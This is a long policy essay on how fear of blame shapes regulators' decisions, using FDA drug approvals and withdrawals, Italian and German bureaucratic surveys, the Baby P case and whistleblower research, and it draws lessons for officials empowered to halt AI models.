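With w at 1, the rule maximises the chance of staying alive, which is what Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour. With w at 1.5, a regulator would refuse a drug that saved 14 patients in every hundred and killed 10, even though refusing it would mean four more deaths per hundred. They give the example of a bone marrow transplant that doctors offered Zeckhauser's wife for breast cancer. The doctors disliked a procedure that killed 4% of patients, but when pressed they guessed it would raise the chance of survival by 10 points. Only a patient with a w above 2.5 would refuse those odds. She had the transplant and recovered.

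A regulator's w can be above 1 without any fear of blame, because many people think that killing is worse than failing to save. An official who shares that belief will refuse some drugs that would save more people than they kill. Fear of blame would raise w further. Viscusi and Zeckhauser believe that both affect the FDA's decisions, but they did not estimate the agency's w, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot readily observe how the FDA balances safety against benefit.

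A survey of judges gives better evidence that the prospect of liability can lead people to pick the more dangerous option. Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two scan injections that differed only in risk. The old one killed ten patients in a million. The best estimate for the new one was between six and seven, though scientists disagreed about whether the true figure was zero or as high as 20. Yet 57% of the judges chose the old drug, and the reason they gave most often was that a known risk carried less liability. If the judges who gave that reason meant it, they were making defensive decisions. However, the case was hypothetical, and nobody asked the judges to act as regulators.

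A regulator who fears blame has a similar reason to prefer a familiar risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine a drug whose side-effect rate might turn out to be 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%, with an average of about 1%. Officials would withdraw it if the rate proved to be 5% or 10%, which has a one-in-ten chance. Otherwise, it would stay on sale with an average rate of about 0.28%. Patients would therefore be better off in the long run than with a drug whose rate was known to be 1%. But the official who approved the uncertain drug would run a one-in-ten risk of an embarrassing withdrawal, which approving the drug with the known rate would avoid.

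This argument for approving uncertain drugs assumes that officials will withdraw the bad ones promptly. If they fear withdrawing a drug as much as approving it, patients will keep getting the high-risk drugs too.

### Deadlines and organised patients

In 1980 GAO put the average drug approval time at 20 months. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a 1993 median of 22 months for standard drugs and 14 months for priority drugs, which offered a major advance. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but 13 years of complaints about delay had apparently not sped up approvals much. By 2003 the medians had fallen to about 12 months for standard drugs and 6 for priority drugs.

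A simple account in which officials always fear approval more than delay can't explain that fall. It came after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies paid a fee with each application and the FDA committed to target times of 12 months for standard reviews, later cut to 10, and 6 months for priority reviews. The fees also paid for hundreds of new reviewers, so part of the improvement had nothing to do with fear, since more staff can shorten a queue even if every reviewer remains just as cautious.

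The timing of approvals is more revealing, because extra staff would not make approvals cluster around a particular date. Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker examined new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reported that approvals after 1992 clustered in the two months before the deadline, a pattern missing from the previous four decades. From 1993 to 2004, the agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in those two months as at any other time in the review cycle.

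Drugs from the pile-up were three times as likely to leave the market later. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most severe kind of label. Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers had left the most difficult cases until last, which would mean those drugs were riskier to begin with, and found none. The late approvals were no more likely to be the first drug in their class, to treat a condition with many hospital admissions or to have gone to outside advisers. Those are rough indicators of difficulty, and the former official writing in Asterisk recalls that FDA staff disagreed with the study.

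Carpenter thinks that missing a deadline mainly hurts the agency's reputation, because investors, analysts and patient groups start asking questions. A missed deadline does not put a drug on sale, so the default was still "off". The law had already required the FDA since 1962 to act on an application within 180 days of filing, but the agency often missed or extended that limit. The agency had agreed to meet the 1992 targets in return for fees, so critics had a firmer date to hold it to, and stalling did it more harm. In the model, b_F rose, and the later safety problems are what one would expect if that led to more missed halts.

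Patient groups made delay damaging to the FDA by showing who was suffering from it. In October 1988, AIDS activists held the "Seize Control of the FDA" protest, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. People with AIDS could identify themselves as victims of a false halt, whereas people who might have been saved by faster approval of a heart drug seldom knew it. Carpenter argues that the threat to the agency's moral standing changed its conduct more than economists' complaints about the "drug lag" between Europe and America did.

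That lag has since disappeared. Among drugs introduced in any country from 1990 to 1994, the FDA found 58 that both the United States and Britain had approved. The United States approved 30 of them first. Some of those approvals probably predate the new deadlines, so the lag with Britain may have been closing before then. The former official in Asterisk writes that the FDA has been the world's fastest drug reviewer in recent years.

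Parents of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, became especially effective advocates. Brennan (2016) reported in *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* that one boy's mother asked a Senate committee to press the FDA to approve a treatment made by the company Sarepta. Later that year Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled staff and approved Sarepta's drug Exondys despite limited evidence that it worked. Schmidt's complaint had implied that no official would want to make such a decision.

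Approving a doubtful drug still brings blame. In 2021, the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment that many of its own advisers thought unproven. Fortune (2022) reported that an 18-month investigation by two House committees found the approval "rife with irregularities" and criticised the regulators for working unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen. The investigators urged the agency to act quickly to prevent a repeat. So b_M had not vanished, but other people had raised b_F, and the balance now varied by disease, depending largely on whether patients were organised.

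### Does the agency fear blame, or do its officials?

In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter explains the FDA's behaviour by the agency's concern for its collective reputation, rather than by individual reviewers' fear. The FDA guards its reputation with the public, Congress, scientists, doctors and drug companies. That reputation gives it power, since companies obey an agency they respect and Congress gives it more authority. On this view, the FDA was protecting itself as an institution both when it was cautious after thalidomide and when it moved faster after the AIDS protests.

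The theory explains the record better than a fixed fear of approval does. But nearly any decision will please one of those audiences, so predicting the next decision requires knowing in advance which audience the agency cares about most. The theory also doesn't separate personal blame from other motives. A reviewer may be cautious to protect the FDA, a career or patients, and neither a refusal nor the review times reveal the motive. What officials told Viscusi and Zeckhauser points to personal responsibility, while the response to deadlines fits both accounts.

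An institution can also shelter its staff from blame. When the FDA acts as a body, its critics often attack "the FDA", and a reviewer with doubts can argue with colleagues without being singled out in public. Schmidt argued that FDA approval also gave companies some protection against certain legal claims, so without the agency, their lawyers would demand even more testing than it did. The recommendation to release a defendant in Kentucky protected judges in much the same way.

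Carpenter and Michael Ting, a political scientist at Columbia University, give a reason to be careful about treating any pattern of errors as evidence of fear. In their model, the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run experiments with public results, submit the product for approval or abandon it. The regulator learns from the results and from how long the firm waited. Each side anticipates the other, so the regulator sees only products that firms thought worth submitting.

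In this model, large firms can run experiments more cheaply than small ones. They get more bad products approved when development is short, but small firms get more approved when it is long. Testing is expensive for a small firm, so if one submits after many experiments, the regulator infers that its product must be good. A large firm can afford to keep testing a mediocre product, and its failure to submit earlier is a bad sign.

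Carpenter and Ting tested this prediction on two sets of drugs. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious new warnings that auditors later found on the labels. For 1,071 drugs approved over about 25 years, they checked whether another highly developed country had withdrawn the drug. Among large firms with long development times, more experienced firms had fewer bad approvals, as predicted. The evidence for the prediction about short development times is thin. The effect was statistically significant only in a sample of 18 drugs and did not appear reliably in the international data.

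The regulator in this model is equally fearful with every firm, yet its mistakes vary with the size of the firm. If a regulator approves many bad products from big companies, the cause could be the mix of products those companies chose to submit, rather than a fear of offending them.

Both kinds of mistake can do great harm, but researchers rarely measure them equally well. Wardell estimated that the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible, but say the method was not rigorous and that they know of no study confirming or refuting it. Researchers can count the warnings, lawsuits and withdrawals that follow a wrongly approved drug, but a wrongly refused drug may leave no such record, which makes it harder to blame someone for the refusal and harder to prove that officials refuse too much.

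### Taking a drug off the market

Once the FDA approves a drug, it stays on the market by default. Of the 548 new drugs the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 16 (about 3%) were later withdrawn, according to figures cited by Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Another 45 received a black box warning after approval.

A low withdrawal rate could come from careful approval or from reluctance to withdraw drugs. Officials would withdraw 3% of approved drugs if 3% proved too dangerous and they removed all of them, or if 12% proved too dangerous and they removed a quarter. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how many of the remaining drugs should have been withdrawn. The rate is also hard to interpret because companies often withdraw products themselves, rare side effects of a drug approved in 1999 had little time to appear, and a strong warning may be a better remedy than withdrawal. Viscusi and Zeckhauser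 read a low rate as a sign that the FDA approves too few drugs, since an agency that approved more uncertain ones would have to remove more of them. Someone who suspects that officials fear blame could read the same rate as a sign that the FDA removes too few.

Withdrawal times are a little more informative. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals worldwide since the 1950s. The median gap between the first report of the harmful reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over time. Some of that delay is reasonable, since a first report often describes a single patient whose illness may have had another cause. In 179 cases, only one country withdrew the drug. The sample leaves out drugs that no country withdrew, so it can't show how often regulators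 failed to act at all.

Vioxx, a painkiller, is the best-known case of a drug regulator acting slowly. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, estimated that patients' use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. According to the Asterisk article, the FDA had failed to act quickly as evidence mounted. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Failing to halt Vioxx therefore badly damaged the FDA's reputation, though individual officials received much less of the blame.

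Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest that an agency might hesitate to withdraw a drug because it doesn't like to admit that the original approval was a mistake, and because patients who take the drug may want to keep it. Their example is Avandia, a diabetes drug that stayed on sale in America after Europe had removed it over heart-attack risk. In November 2013 the FDA lifted most of its limits on Avandia, after a fresh look at a large trial did not find the higher risk. An outsider in 2010 could reasonably have taken the FDA's reluctance for fear, and some of it may have been, but the decision to keep the drug available looks better now than it did then.

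### Elevidys, 2025

In 2025, an FDA halt on Elevidys brought personal blame on a named official within days. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by Sarepta, which also makes Exondys. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies and vaccines, had approved Elevidys in 2023 and widened its use in 2024, both times against the advice of agency reviewers. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who had long criticised approvals based on weak evidence, took over the centre in May 2025.

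In March 2025 Sarepta disclosed that a 16-year-old boy had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June it disclosed a second teenager's death. Neither patient could walk. Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk but kept supplying it for those who could. In mid-July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same virus to carry genes into the body.

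On 18 July, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, saying it had found no new safety problem in patients who could walk. Because the FDA had only requested the halt, the drug would stay on sale unless the company agreed or the agency went further. On 21 July, Sarepta reversed its decision and said it would pause shipments from the end of the next day to keep a good working relationship with the agency.

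Critics then focused on Prasad, although the commissioner, Marty Makary, had publicly supported the halt. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with access to President Trump, accused Prasad of being a leftist undermining the president. Writers on the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages attacked Prasad's record on treatments for serious diseases, and families of boys with Duchenne objected to losing access.

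On 28 July the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. It had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil, which it had begun investigating a few days earlier, was unrelated to the treatment. Prasad left the agency on 29 July. The health department said that he did not want to be a distraction, while Politico reported that Trump had ordered him removed over the objections of Makary and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On 9 August the department announced that Prasad would return at the FDA's request.

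In November 2025 the agency made the narrower restriction permanent, limiting Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk and requiring a black box warning about liver failure. In practice this resembled the position Sarepta had adopted voluntarily in June. Prasad left for a second time in spring 2026, after disputes over vaccines and other gene therapies.

Prasad's departure is not clear evidence that an official lost a job for stopping a dangerous drug, because the halt was only one of several grievances. Loomer's attacks focused on Prasad's past support for left-wing politicians and old remarks about Trump. Prasad had also restricted COVID vaccines, and in July the centre had turned down treatments from other companies, including one for the heart damage that Duchenne causes. The timing does not show that the halt was the reason either, because by the day Prasad left, the FDA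 had already given way on shipments to patients who could walk, so removing Prasad was not necessary to restore their supply.

The halt probably still mattered, because it gave critics sympathetic, identifiable people who had lost something and made an obscure official newsworthy. The official might not have had to leave if they had had fewer enemies, and might not have returned without the support of Makary and Kennedy. The personal consequences of the halt therefore depended heavily on things unrelated to the evidence about the drug.

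Prasad halted Elevidys despite these risks, so fear did not prevent the decision. The case fits the earlier expectation that someone who did not sign a release finds it easier to withdraw the product. Prasad could act without admitting a personal mistake, whereas Marks would have had to explain two approvals. But Prasad was also known to distrust such drugs, and one case can't separate the two explanations. The more important effect may be on other officials, who have seen how quickly a request to a company could become a campaign against a person. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the halts that officials decide not to attempt.

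### What carries over to AI

The famous stories about an overcautious FDA are about drug approval, and most government overseers of AI have no approval power. In the United States, they are more like officials deciding whether to withdraw a drug that people already use and would miss. Experience with drugs therefore suggests that AI halts may come slowly, although the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on approvals. If Congress adopted the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act, the FDA's approval record would become the better guide, including what happened after companies and patients found ways to put pressure on the agency over delays.

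Some AI developers defend early release by saying that they learn about risks from real use and can then correct them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's example shows that early release benefits users over time only if somebody removes the systems that turn out badly. A regulator or chief executive who fears the embarrassment of a withdrawal may not do so. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, so learning about its risks is much less useful.

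AI overseers also have much poorer evidence than drug regulators because of gaps in AI incident reporting. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a study of 381 drugs approved from 1990 to 2004. In the two years after approval, the FDA's reporting system received an average of 308 reports of harmful reactions per drug, including 56 deaths. Many of those deaths may have had other causes, as the FDA decided about the boy in Brazil, but officials had reports to examine.

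Kelsey was proved right only because other countries had made the opposite choice. An AI overseer could get similar proof if a system were halted in one country and went on to do harm in another. A company that withdraws a model worldwide, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a letter that covered only foreign nationals, removes that comparison. The official who prompted the withdrawal is then less likely ever to be proved right.

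Users of an AI system can usually switch to another, while families facing Duchenne have few treatments, so users may oppose a halt less strongly. Businesses that have built their products on a single model could be more like those families, and they would have more money to oppose a halt.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an order halting a model would lapse after 45 or 90 days. The FDA's deadlines suggest a risk in this. Approvals clustered before the FDA's target dates, even though a drug stayed off the market if its reviewer missed the date. A Commerce Secretary could face greater pressure, because missing the date would end the halt.

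## Recognising blame avoidance inside an agency

An overseer who fears blame often does something that looks diligent but leaves the default in place, and rarely refuses outright to decide. In the drug experiment, subjects who were held accountable stalled or passed the choice to someone else. An official with a real caseload can do the same for months and give a respectable reason each time.

### Why blame matters more than credit

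Much of the research starts from Weaver's (1986) claim in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to voters' "negativity bias", a tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. A decision that helps and hurts people equally therefore loses a politician more support than it wins.

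Weaver listed several ways of escaping blame. An official with a worrying test report could use any of them:

- Under "agenda limitation", the official leaves the report off the agenda for the next meeting.
- A scapegoat could be the developer, whom the official accuses of supplying poor data.
- "Passing the buck" would mean sending the report to another department.
- "Jumping on the bandwagon" would mean waiting until other regulators have acted and then joining them.

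Weaver also argued that politicians give up discretion to avoid blame, even when using it could earn them credit. The standard example is index-linked benefits, which rise with inflation automatically, so nobody has to vote for or against each increase. Similarly, a rule that withdrew an AI model whenever it failed a specified test could make halts more likely, because no one would have to choose to sign one.

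Weaver was writing about elected politicians, and most overseers are unelected. But officials answer to politicians, who seem to share voters' tendency to blame more readily than they praise. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reported research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen in which politicians held public managers responsible mainly when results were poor. If that applies to AI, an agency that prevents a disaster can expect little credit for it.

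Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) point out in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* that people try to avoid blame when they perceive a threat to their goals, whether or not the threat is real. Someone who feels secure in office may carry out an unpopular policy without taking precautions against blame. Two people in the same post, with the same evidence, may therefore behave differently. Hinterleitner and Sager also argue that officeholders put most of their effort into the issues they expect to provoke the strongest reaction from politicians, the press and the public. These are not necessarily the most dangerous issues.

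### Hood's three kinds of strategy

*The Blame Game* (2010), by the political scientist Christopher Hood, sorts ways of avoiding blame into three kinds, which Massey's review lists as presentational, agency and policy strategies. Suppose testers tell an official that a popular AI model helps amateurs break into hospital networks, and the official privately thinks it should come off the market.

Officials use presentational strategies to influence how the public sees a decision. The official could announce that the agency is "working closely with the developer", stress that the testers disagree about details, or publish the findings on a day when the press is busy with other news. The model stays in use, and the public hears that someone is dealing with the problem. An official who does halt a model can use the same methods, for example by calling the halt a maintenance pause.

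Agency strategies move responsibility to someone else by delegating a decision, spreading it across many people or postponing it. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who often rely on expert commissions to back their decisions on whether to release dangerous criminals early. The official with the hospital problem could refer it to a committee, ask three departments to sign jointly, or send it up to a minister. Referring it to a committee is sometimes right, because the committee knows more. Delegation also has limits, since an official needs the formal authority to hand a task over, colleagues may refuse it, and nobody can delegate everything.

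Issuing a warning instead of an order is an agency strategy too, since it leaves the decision with the company. The FDA started with a request in the Elevidys case, though agencies also do this for ordinary reasons such as speed. In the threshold model, a warning appeals to an overseer who fears blame from both sides. It provokes little of the anger that an order would (b_F), and it gives the overseer a letter to point to if the harm occurs, which lowers b_M. The warning reduces the harm only if the company acts on it.

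Policy strategies rely on rules and routines that limit how much an individual can be blamed. An official using them follows the procedure closely, waits for a test score to cross a published threshold, and orders one more test because the manual mentions it. Another test can be useful if the official can say in advance which result would lead to a halt. If no result would, the test only delays the decision.

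Procedure can also push officials towards halting. If the manual requires them to suspend a model after any critical finding, an official who leaves it running will have to explain why they departed from the rules. Kentucky's judges faced similar pressure in the opposite direction once the law recommended release.

Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish what officeholders do to avoid blame before anything goes wrong from what they do afterwards. The later behaviour, which includes denials, excuses and scapegoating, is easy to see because it happens in public. The earlier behaviour determines whether a halt takes place, and it leaves a file of meetings, referrals and test requests that looks much like a careful official's.

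Some of this caution is useful. Massey's review notes Hood's view that fear of blame also deters people from bending health and safety rules or tolerating corruption. An overseer who never worried about blame might skip the tests.

### How often managers admit to it

*C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), short for "cover your ass", is the best-known attempt to count defensive decisions. It surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. The questionnaire explained what a defensive decision was and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Four out of five managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

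Managers at the top of the six-level hierarchy reported about as many defensive decisions as those at the bottom, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The third of managers whose work was directly influenced by elected local politicians also reported no more than the rest. This is a little surprising, since several managers named politics as a cause. Artinger and colleagues suggest that managers may have used politics as a scapegoat.

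When asked for an example of a defensive decision, managers most often described avoiding a conflict with colleagues or subordinates (35% of examples). Another 19% of examples involved giving in to pressure from superiors, and 13% involved a lack of resources, usually staff. Few managers thought legal consequences were important, whereas lawsuits are a major worry for doctors. One manager kept a senior colleague in the team despite expecting severe harm to the service, because moving the person would have caused a conflict. Sixteen months later, parts of the service had stalled and staff were looking for other jobs. Another manager, under pressure from superiors, gave a post to an internal candidate although an outsider was better qualified.

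These causes suggest that colleagues may influence an AI overseer as much as the press does. A safety official who wants to halt a product has to face the team that built it, and a manager who can't bring themselves to transfer one difficult colleague may find that harder than a hostile newspaper article. In both examples, the manager did the easier thing, which in the first meant changing nothing.

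Managers barely mentioned fear in their own stories. About 11% of those who suggested a general cause said that people were afraid, but they mostly meant their colleagues, and none of the examples described anyone as overly afraid. Perhaps people recognise fear in others more easily than in themselves. It is also possible that the survey measured a broader habit of avoiding trouble, of which fear of blame is only one part.

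The team's attitude to mistakes had the strongest statistical link with defensive decisions. Artinger and colleagues asked whether people responded to an error by first looking for who was responsible or for a way to prevent it next time, whether it was safe to take a risk, and whether it was wise to hide a mistake. Managers in teams that handled mistakes more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions. So did managers who spoke up more to their own superiors, although that link was weaker. All the factors in the survey together explained only about 13% of the variation between managers, leaving most of it unexplained.

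Survey figures on blame avoidance depend on who responds and how honestly. The head of each section received an invitation and passed it down the hierarchy. Artinger and colleagues estimated that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of about 20,000 managers, but the exact number is unknown. Superiors who expected embarrassing answers may never have forwarded it, and respondents may have played down their own behaviour, so the researchers regard their figure for blame avoidance as conservative.

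The estimate could also be too high. The question told managers that decisions in organisations are "frequently" defensive before asking about their own, and a decision can have a defensive component without being second best. *Abuse of Abuse of Office* (di Martino, 2026) reports on a survey of Italian procurement officials by Stefano Battini and Francesco Decarolis. The officials chose defensively in 10–20% of cases when the researchers described typical situations without mentioning defensive decisions, and in 30–50% when the researchers asked about them directly, as the German question did.

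Even the lower Italian figure implies that an official would make one defensive choice in every five to ten decisions, which would matter a great deal if one of those choices concerned a dangerous system. *Play it safe!* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) reports preliminary findings that defensive decisions were even more common in private firms.

### Testing the effect of the team

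A survey can't show that a blaming team causes defensive decisions, because managers who decide defensively may describe their teams as harsh to excuse themselves. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, took a step towards separating these explanations by questioning 153 people at two different times. People who felt that their team was safe for taking risks decided less defensively, while those who feared for their jobs were more likely to decide defensively. The questionnaire counts passing a risky decision to a colleague or manager as avoidance, which is close to Hood's agency strategy.

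In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in one large organisation written scenarios that varied in psychological safety and authentic leadership. Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can take risks or admit mistakes without punishment. Authentic leadership means roughly that a leader is open about their reasons and acts on the values they profess. Managers chose more defensively when both were low. Authentic leadership made up for low psychological safety, but had no added effect where safety was already high.

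That result is encouraging for someone setting up a post with the power to halt AI systems, because one trustworthy superior might be enough to protect an overseer whose colleagues are hostile. But the managers were responding to imagined situations in which the blame came from inside the organisation. A supportive boss can promise not to punish a mistaken halt but can't control senators, newspapers or angry customers. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate.

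### Italy's fear of signing

German managers said they worried little about the law, but Italian officials have complained for years that they are afraid to sign anything. Until 2024, abuse of office was a crime in Italy. De Paolis's *Italy's Misguided, and Possibly Illegal, Repeal of the Abuse of Office Offense* gives the example of an honest mayor in a small town, where prominent people know each other. The best bid for a building project may come from an acquaintance. If the mayor accepts it, the opposition can report a conflict of interest, and the mayor may face a criminal investigation.

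Critics of the offence pointed out that about 5,000 prosecutions had led to only nine convictions. Officials still had reason to worry, because a case could do damage without a conviction. According to di Martino, a politician sent for trial shortly before an election could not stand in it, so a career might stall whatever the verdict. The accuser risked little. A company could use a complaint in much the same way against an official who had halted its model, by alleging that the official favoured a competitor.

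The figure of nine convictions is hard to interpret. Di Martino warns that reliable official data are hard to find in Italy and that people disagree about what the data show. A low conviction rate could mean that most accusations were baseless, as supporters of repeal argued. It could also reflect a 2020 reform that limited the offence to breaches of rules that left the official no discretion. Di Martino lists earlier convictions for conduct that few people would defend. In one case, a council hired staff for a project that did not exist and used some of them to run errands for councillors.

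Italy's Parliament repealed the offence of abuse of office in 2024. Giuseppe Busia, the head of the country's anti-corruption authority, objected that favouritism in public tenders could now go unpunished, and a European Commission spokesman said the repeal decriminalised an important form of corruption. De Paolis notes that 25 of the 27 EU countries punish such conduct and that Parliament created no new administrative offences in its place. Supporters answered that other laws still covered the worst cases. In 2025 the Constitutional Court held that the UN Convention against Corruption did not oblige Italy to keep the offence. Similarly, a law that protects honest AI overseers from accusations can also protect one who halts a company's product as a favour to its rival.

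Here too, fear favoured the default: when a mayor had to sign before a road could go ahead, an unsigned contract meant no road.

Italian lawmakers have tried to discourage officials from avoiding decisions. Lorenzoni (2023), in *Defensive Bureaucracy in Italy*, explains that when an office misses its deadline, its silence generally counts as consent, so an official can no longer block an application simply by ignoring it. Since 2012, failing to decide or deciding late has also counted against officials in their appraisals and in disciplinary cases. In 2020 a decree temporarily made officials liable to the state for financial damage caused by their actions only if they had caused it on purpose. This limit did not cover damage caused by omissions or inertia.

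In the threshold model, the 2020 decree reduced an official's expected loss from signing but not from doing nothing. The same protection would lower the halt threshold for an AI overseer who must sign to halt a system, but would encourage releases if the overseer must sign to release it. Lorenzoni thought in 2023 that it was too early to assess the reform's effects, and that the older measures had not ended the fear of signing.

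Some evidence covers what officials did as well as what they said. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis compared the timing of tenders for public works with the activity of the Court of Auditors, which pursues officials for wasting public money. They also took the market for liability insurance sold to officials as evidence that the fear was real. Buying insurance does show that people perceive a risk, but an insured official may then sign as readily as anyone else. Di Martino reports that, in the later survey, Battini and Decarolis found that defensive behaviour existed but had slowed procurement only modestly. The officials blamed confusing administrative law and poor training more than the threat of prosecution. They worried about prosecution, but also about their superiors, the auditors and the press.

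None of this measures how officials behaved before and after the criminal law changed, so Italy doesn't prove that removing liability makes officials act. Di Martino suspects that the fear was partly a false belief, which officials repeated because everyone else did. If so, the fear could still do harm, because overseers respond to the blame they expect, but explaining the real risks to them might do as much good as changing the law.

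### When blame made officials intervene

In English child protection, fear of blame has worked in the opposite direction. Peter Connelly, whom newspapers first called Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months. He had been abused at home for months despite repeated visits from social workers. Most of the public learned of the case in November 2008, when a criminal trial ended. *The Sun* campaigned for the staff involved to be dismissed, and in December the children's secretary, Ed Balls, removed Haringey's director of children's services, Sharon Shoesmith.

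In England, a child normally stays with their family unless a court orders otherwise, so a council that wants to take a child into care against the parents' wishes has to apply to the court. Similarly, an AI system already in use keeps running unless someone halts it. Leaving a child in a dangerous home corresponds to a missed halt, and removing a child who would have been safe corresponds to a false halt.

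Councils made 367 care applications in June 2008, 592 in November, 716 in December and 739 in March 2009, according to The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*. Irwin Mitchell's *Care proceedings and the Baby P effect* gives totals of 6,488 for the year to March 2009 and 8,694 for the following year, a rise of about a third. By the year to March 2012, the annual total had passed 10,000. Bail judges who became stricter before an election relaxed soon afterwards, but English councils were still filing far more applications than before three years later.

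The publicity probably didn't cause the whole increase. In CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* (2009), the November figure is 96 higher than October's, which puts October at 496. Applications had therefore already risen by 129 since June, about a third of the total increase up to March. Biehal, Baldwin and colleagues (2018) report that referrals and interventions generally also began rising several months before the death became public. They conclude that public scrutiny almost certainly contributed to the increase but was unlikely to be its only cause.

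A rise in applications also does not prove that officials had lowered their threshold for intervening. The chief executive of Cafcass, the body that represents children in the family courts, told Community Care that reports of children at risk had gone up by 40% in some areas. A council that receives more reports of real danger will make more applications even if its standards stay the same. But Cafcass thought councils might have lowered their threshold, and two of its studies offer some support. CYP Now's *Councils intervene earlier to take children into care* reported that the share of children who had never been involved with children's services before rose from 11.5% in the applications studied in 2009 to 19.8% in the later study. Councils may have been acting sooner, or neighbours and teachers may have been reporting families nobody had noticed before.

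It is harder to say whether the extra applications were a mistake. Cafcass saw no evidence that councils were taking children into care needlessly. But, as with jailed defendants, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If councils had been too slow to apply before 2008, the scandal may have moved them closer to the right threshold.

The surge caused problems. CYP Now's *Baby P effect leads to independent guardian delays* reported that Cafcass, which assigns guardians to speak for children in court, did so within two days for a smaller share of children. CYP Now's *Local authorities voice concern over impact of Baby Peter case* described a study for the Local Government Association that found lower staff morale in some places and more concerns reported by the public and other agencies. A wave of AI halts after a scandal could similarly leave testers with less time for each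 system.

Several things made inaction more frightening than action here. The victim was a small child whom everyone could picture. Social workers had seen him many times, so officials could hardly claim ignorance, and a named director had lost her job. Applying to a court also let a council share the decision with a judge. Officials could therefore pass on responsibility by intervening, whereas an AI overseer who refers a problem upwards usually leaves the system running. A disaster that followed a written warning about an AI system would create the first three conditions, and could then affect overseers of other systems for years.

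### Observable signs

Outsiders can seldom see an overseer's motives. Lorenzoni quotes Battini and Decarolis's description of defensive bureaucracy as a matter of delays that the law permits and "formal acts that conceal substantial inertia". Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, so a repeated pattern is more telling than one instance:

- The overseer orders another test, and nobody can say which result would lead to a halt.
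- A question goes to a committee or a superior without a date for an answer, although the overseer has the power to settle it.
- The agency's own analysis supports an order, but the company receives a warning or a request.
- Leaders hire outside reviewers after they have already made up their minds.
- Staff give unwelcome advice only in conversation, or written advice becomes milder each time it moves up a level.
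- After an error, people ask who signed before they ask what went wrong.
- Halts become much more common just after a scandal elsewhere, while the evidence about the halted systems is no stronger than before.

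## What stopping or objecting costs a career

An employee who softens a written warning, or gives it only in conversation, may be judging the risk to their career correctly. Most of what researchers know about that risk comes from studying whistleblowers, people who report their employer's wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. Whistleblowers have no power to stop anything themselves, which limits the comparison with overseers. But both get in the way of an employer's plans, and there are enough whistleblowers for researchers to measure what happens to their careers.

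### Two very different estimates of retaliation

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all the reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004, just over 200, to find out who exposed each one. In the 2007 version, they credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. Before Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% of the cases.

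Employees who came forward often said they had suffered for it. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a forensic accounting firm, quoted the paper's finding that in 82% of cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. These are allegations from few people, since the 82% covers only the named employees in about 40 cases (a fifth of 200).

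Surveys give a much lower rate. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey of American workers, summarised by the CFA Institute, 45% had seen wrongdoing at work, and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation. That was 46% higher than in 2009, which implies a 2009 rate of about 15%.

Much of the gap probably comes from how people get into each sample. A whistleblower's name usually becomes public because the matter reached a court or a newspaper, and some people go to court because they lost their job. Someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem never enters the fraud sample. The survey includes such people, along with those who reported minor matters, such as a colleague's padded expenses, which give a company little reason to retaliate. It may have missed some of the worst cases if people who lost their jobs over a report had left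 the workforce. The rate for reports that threaten a company's main business probably lies between the two figures.

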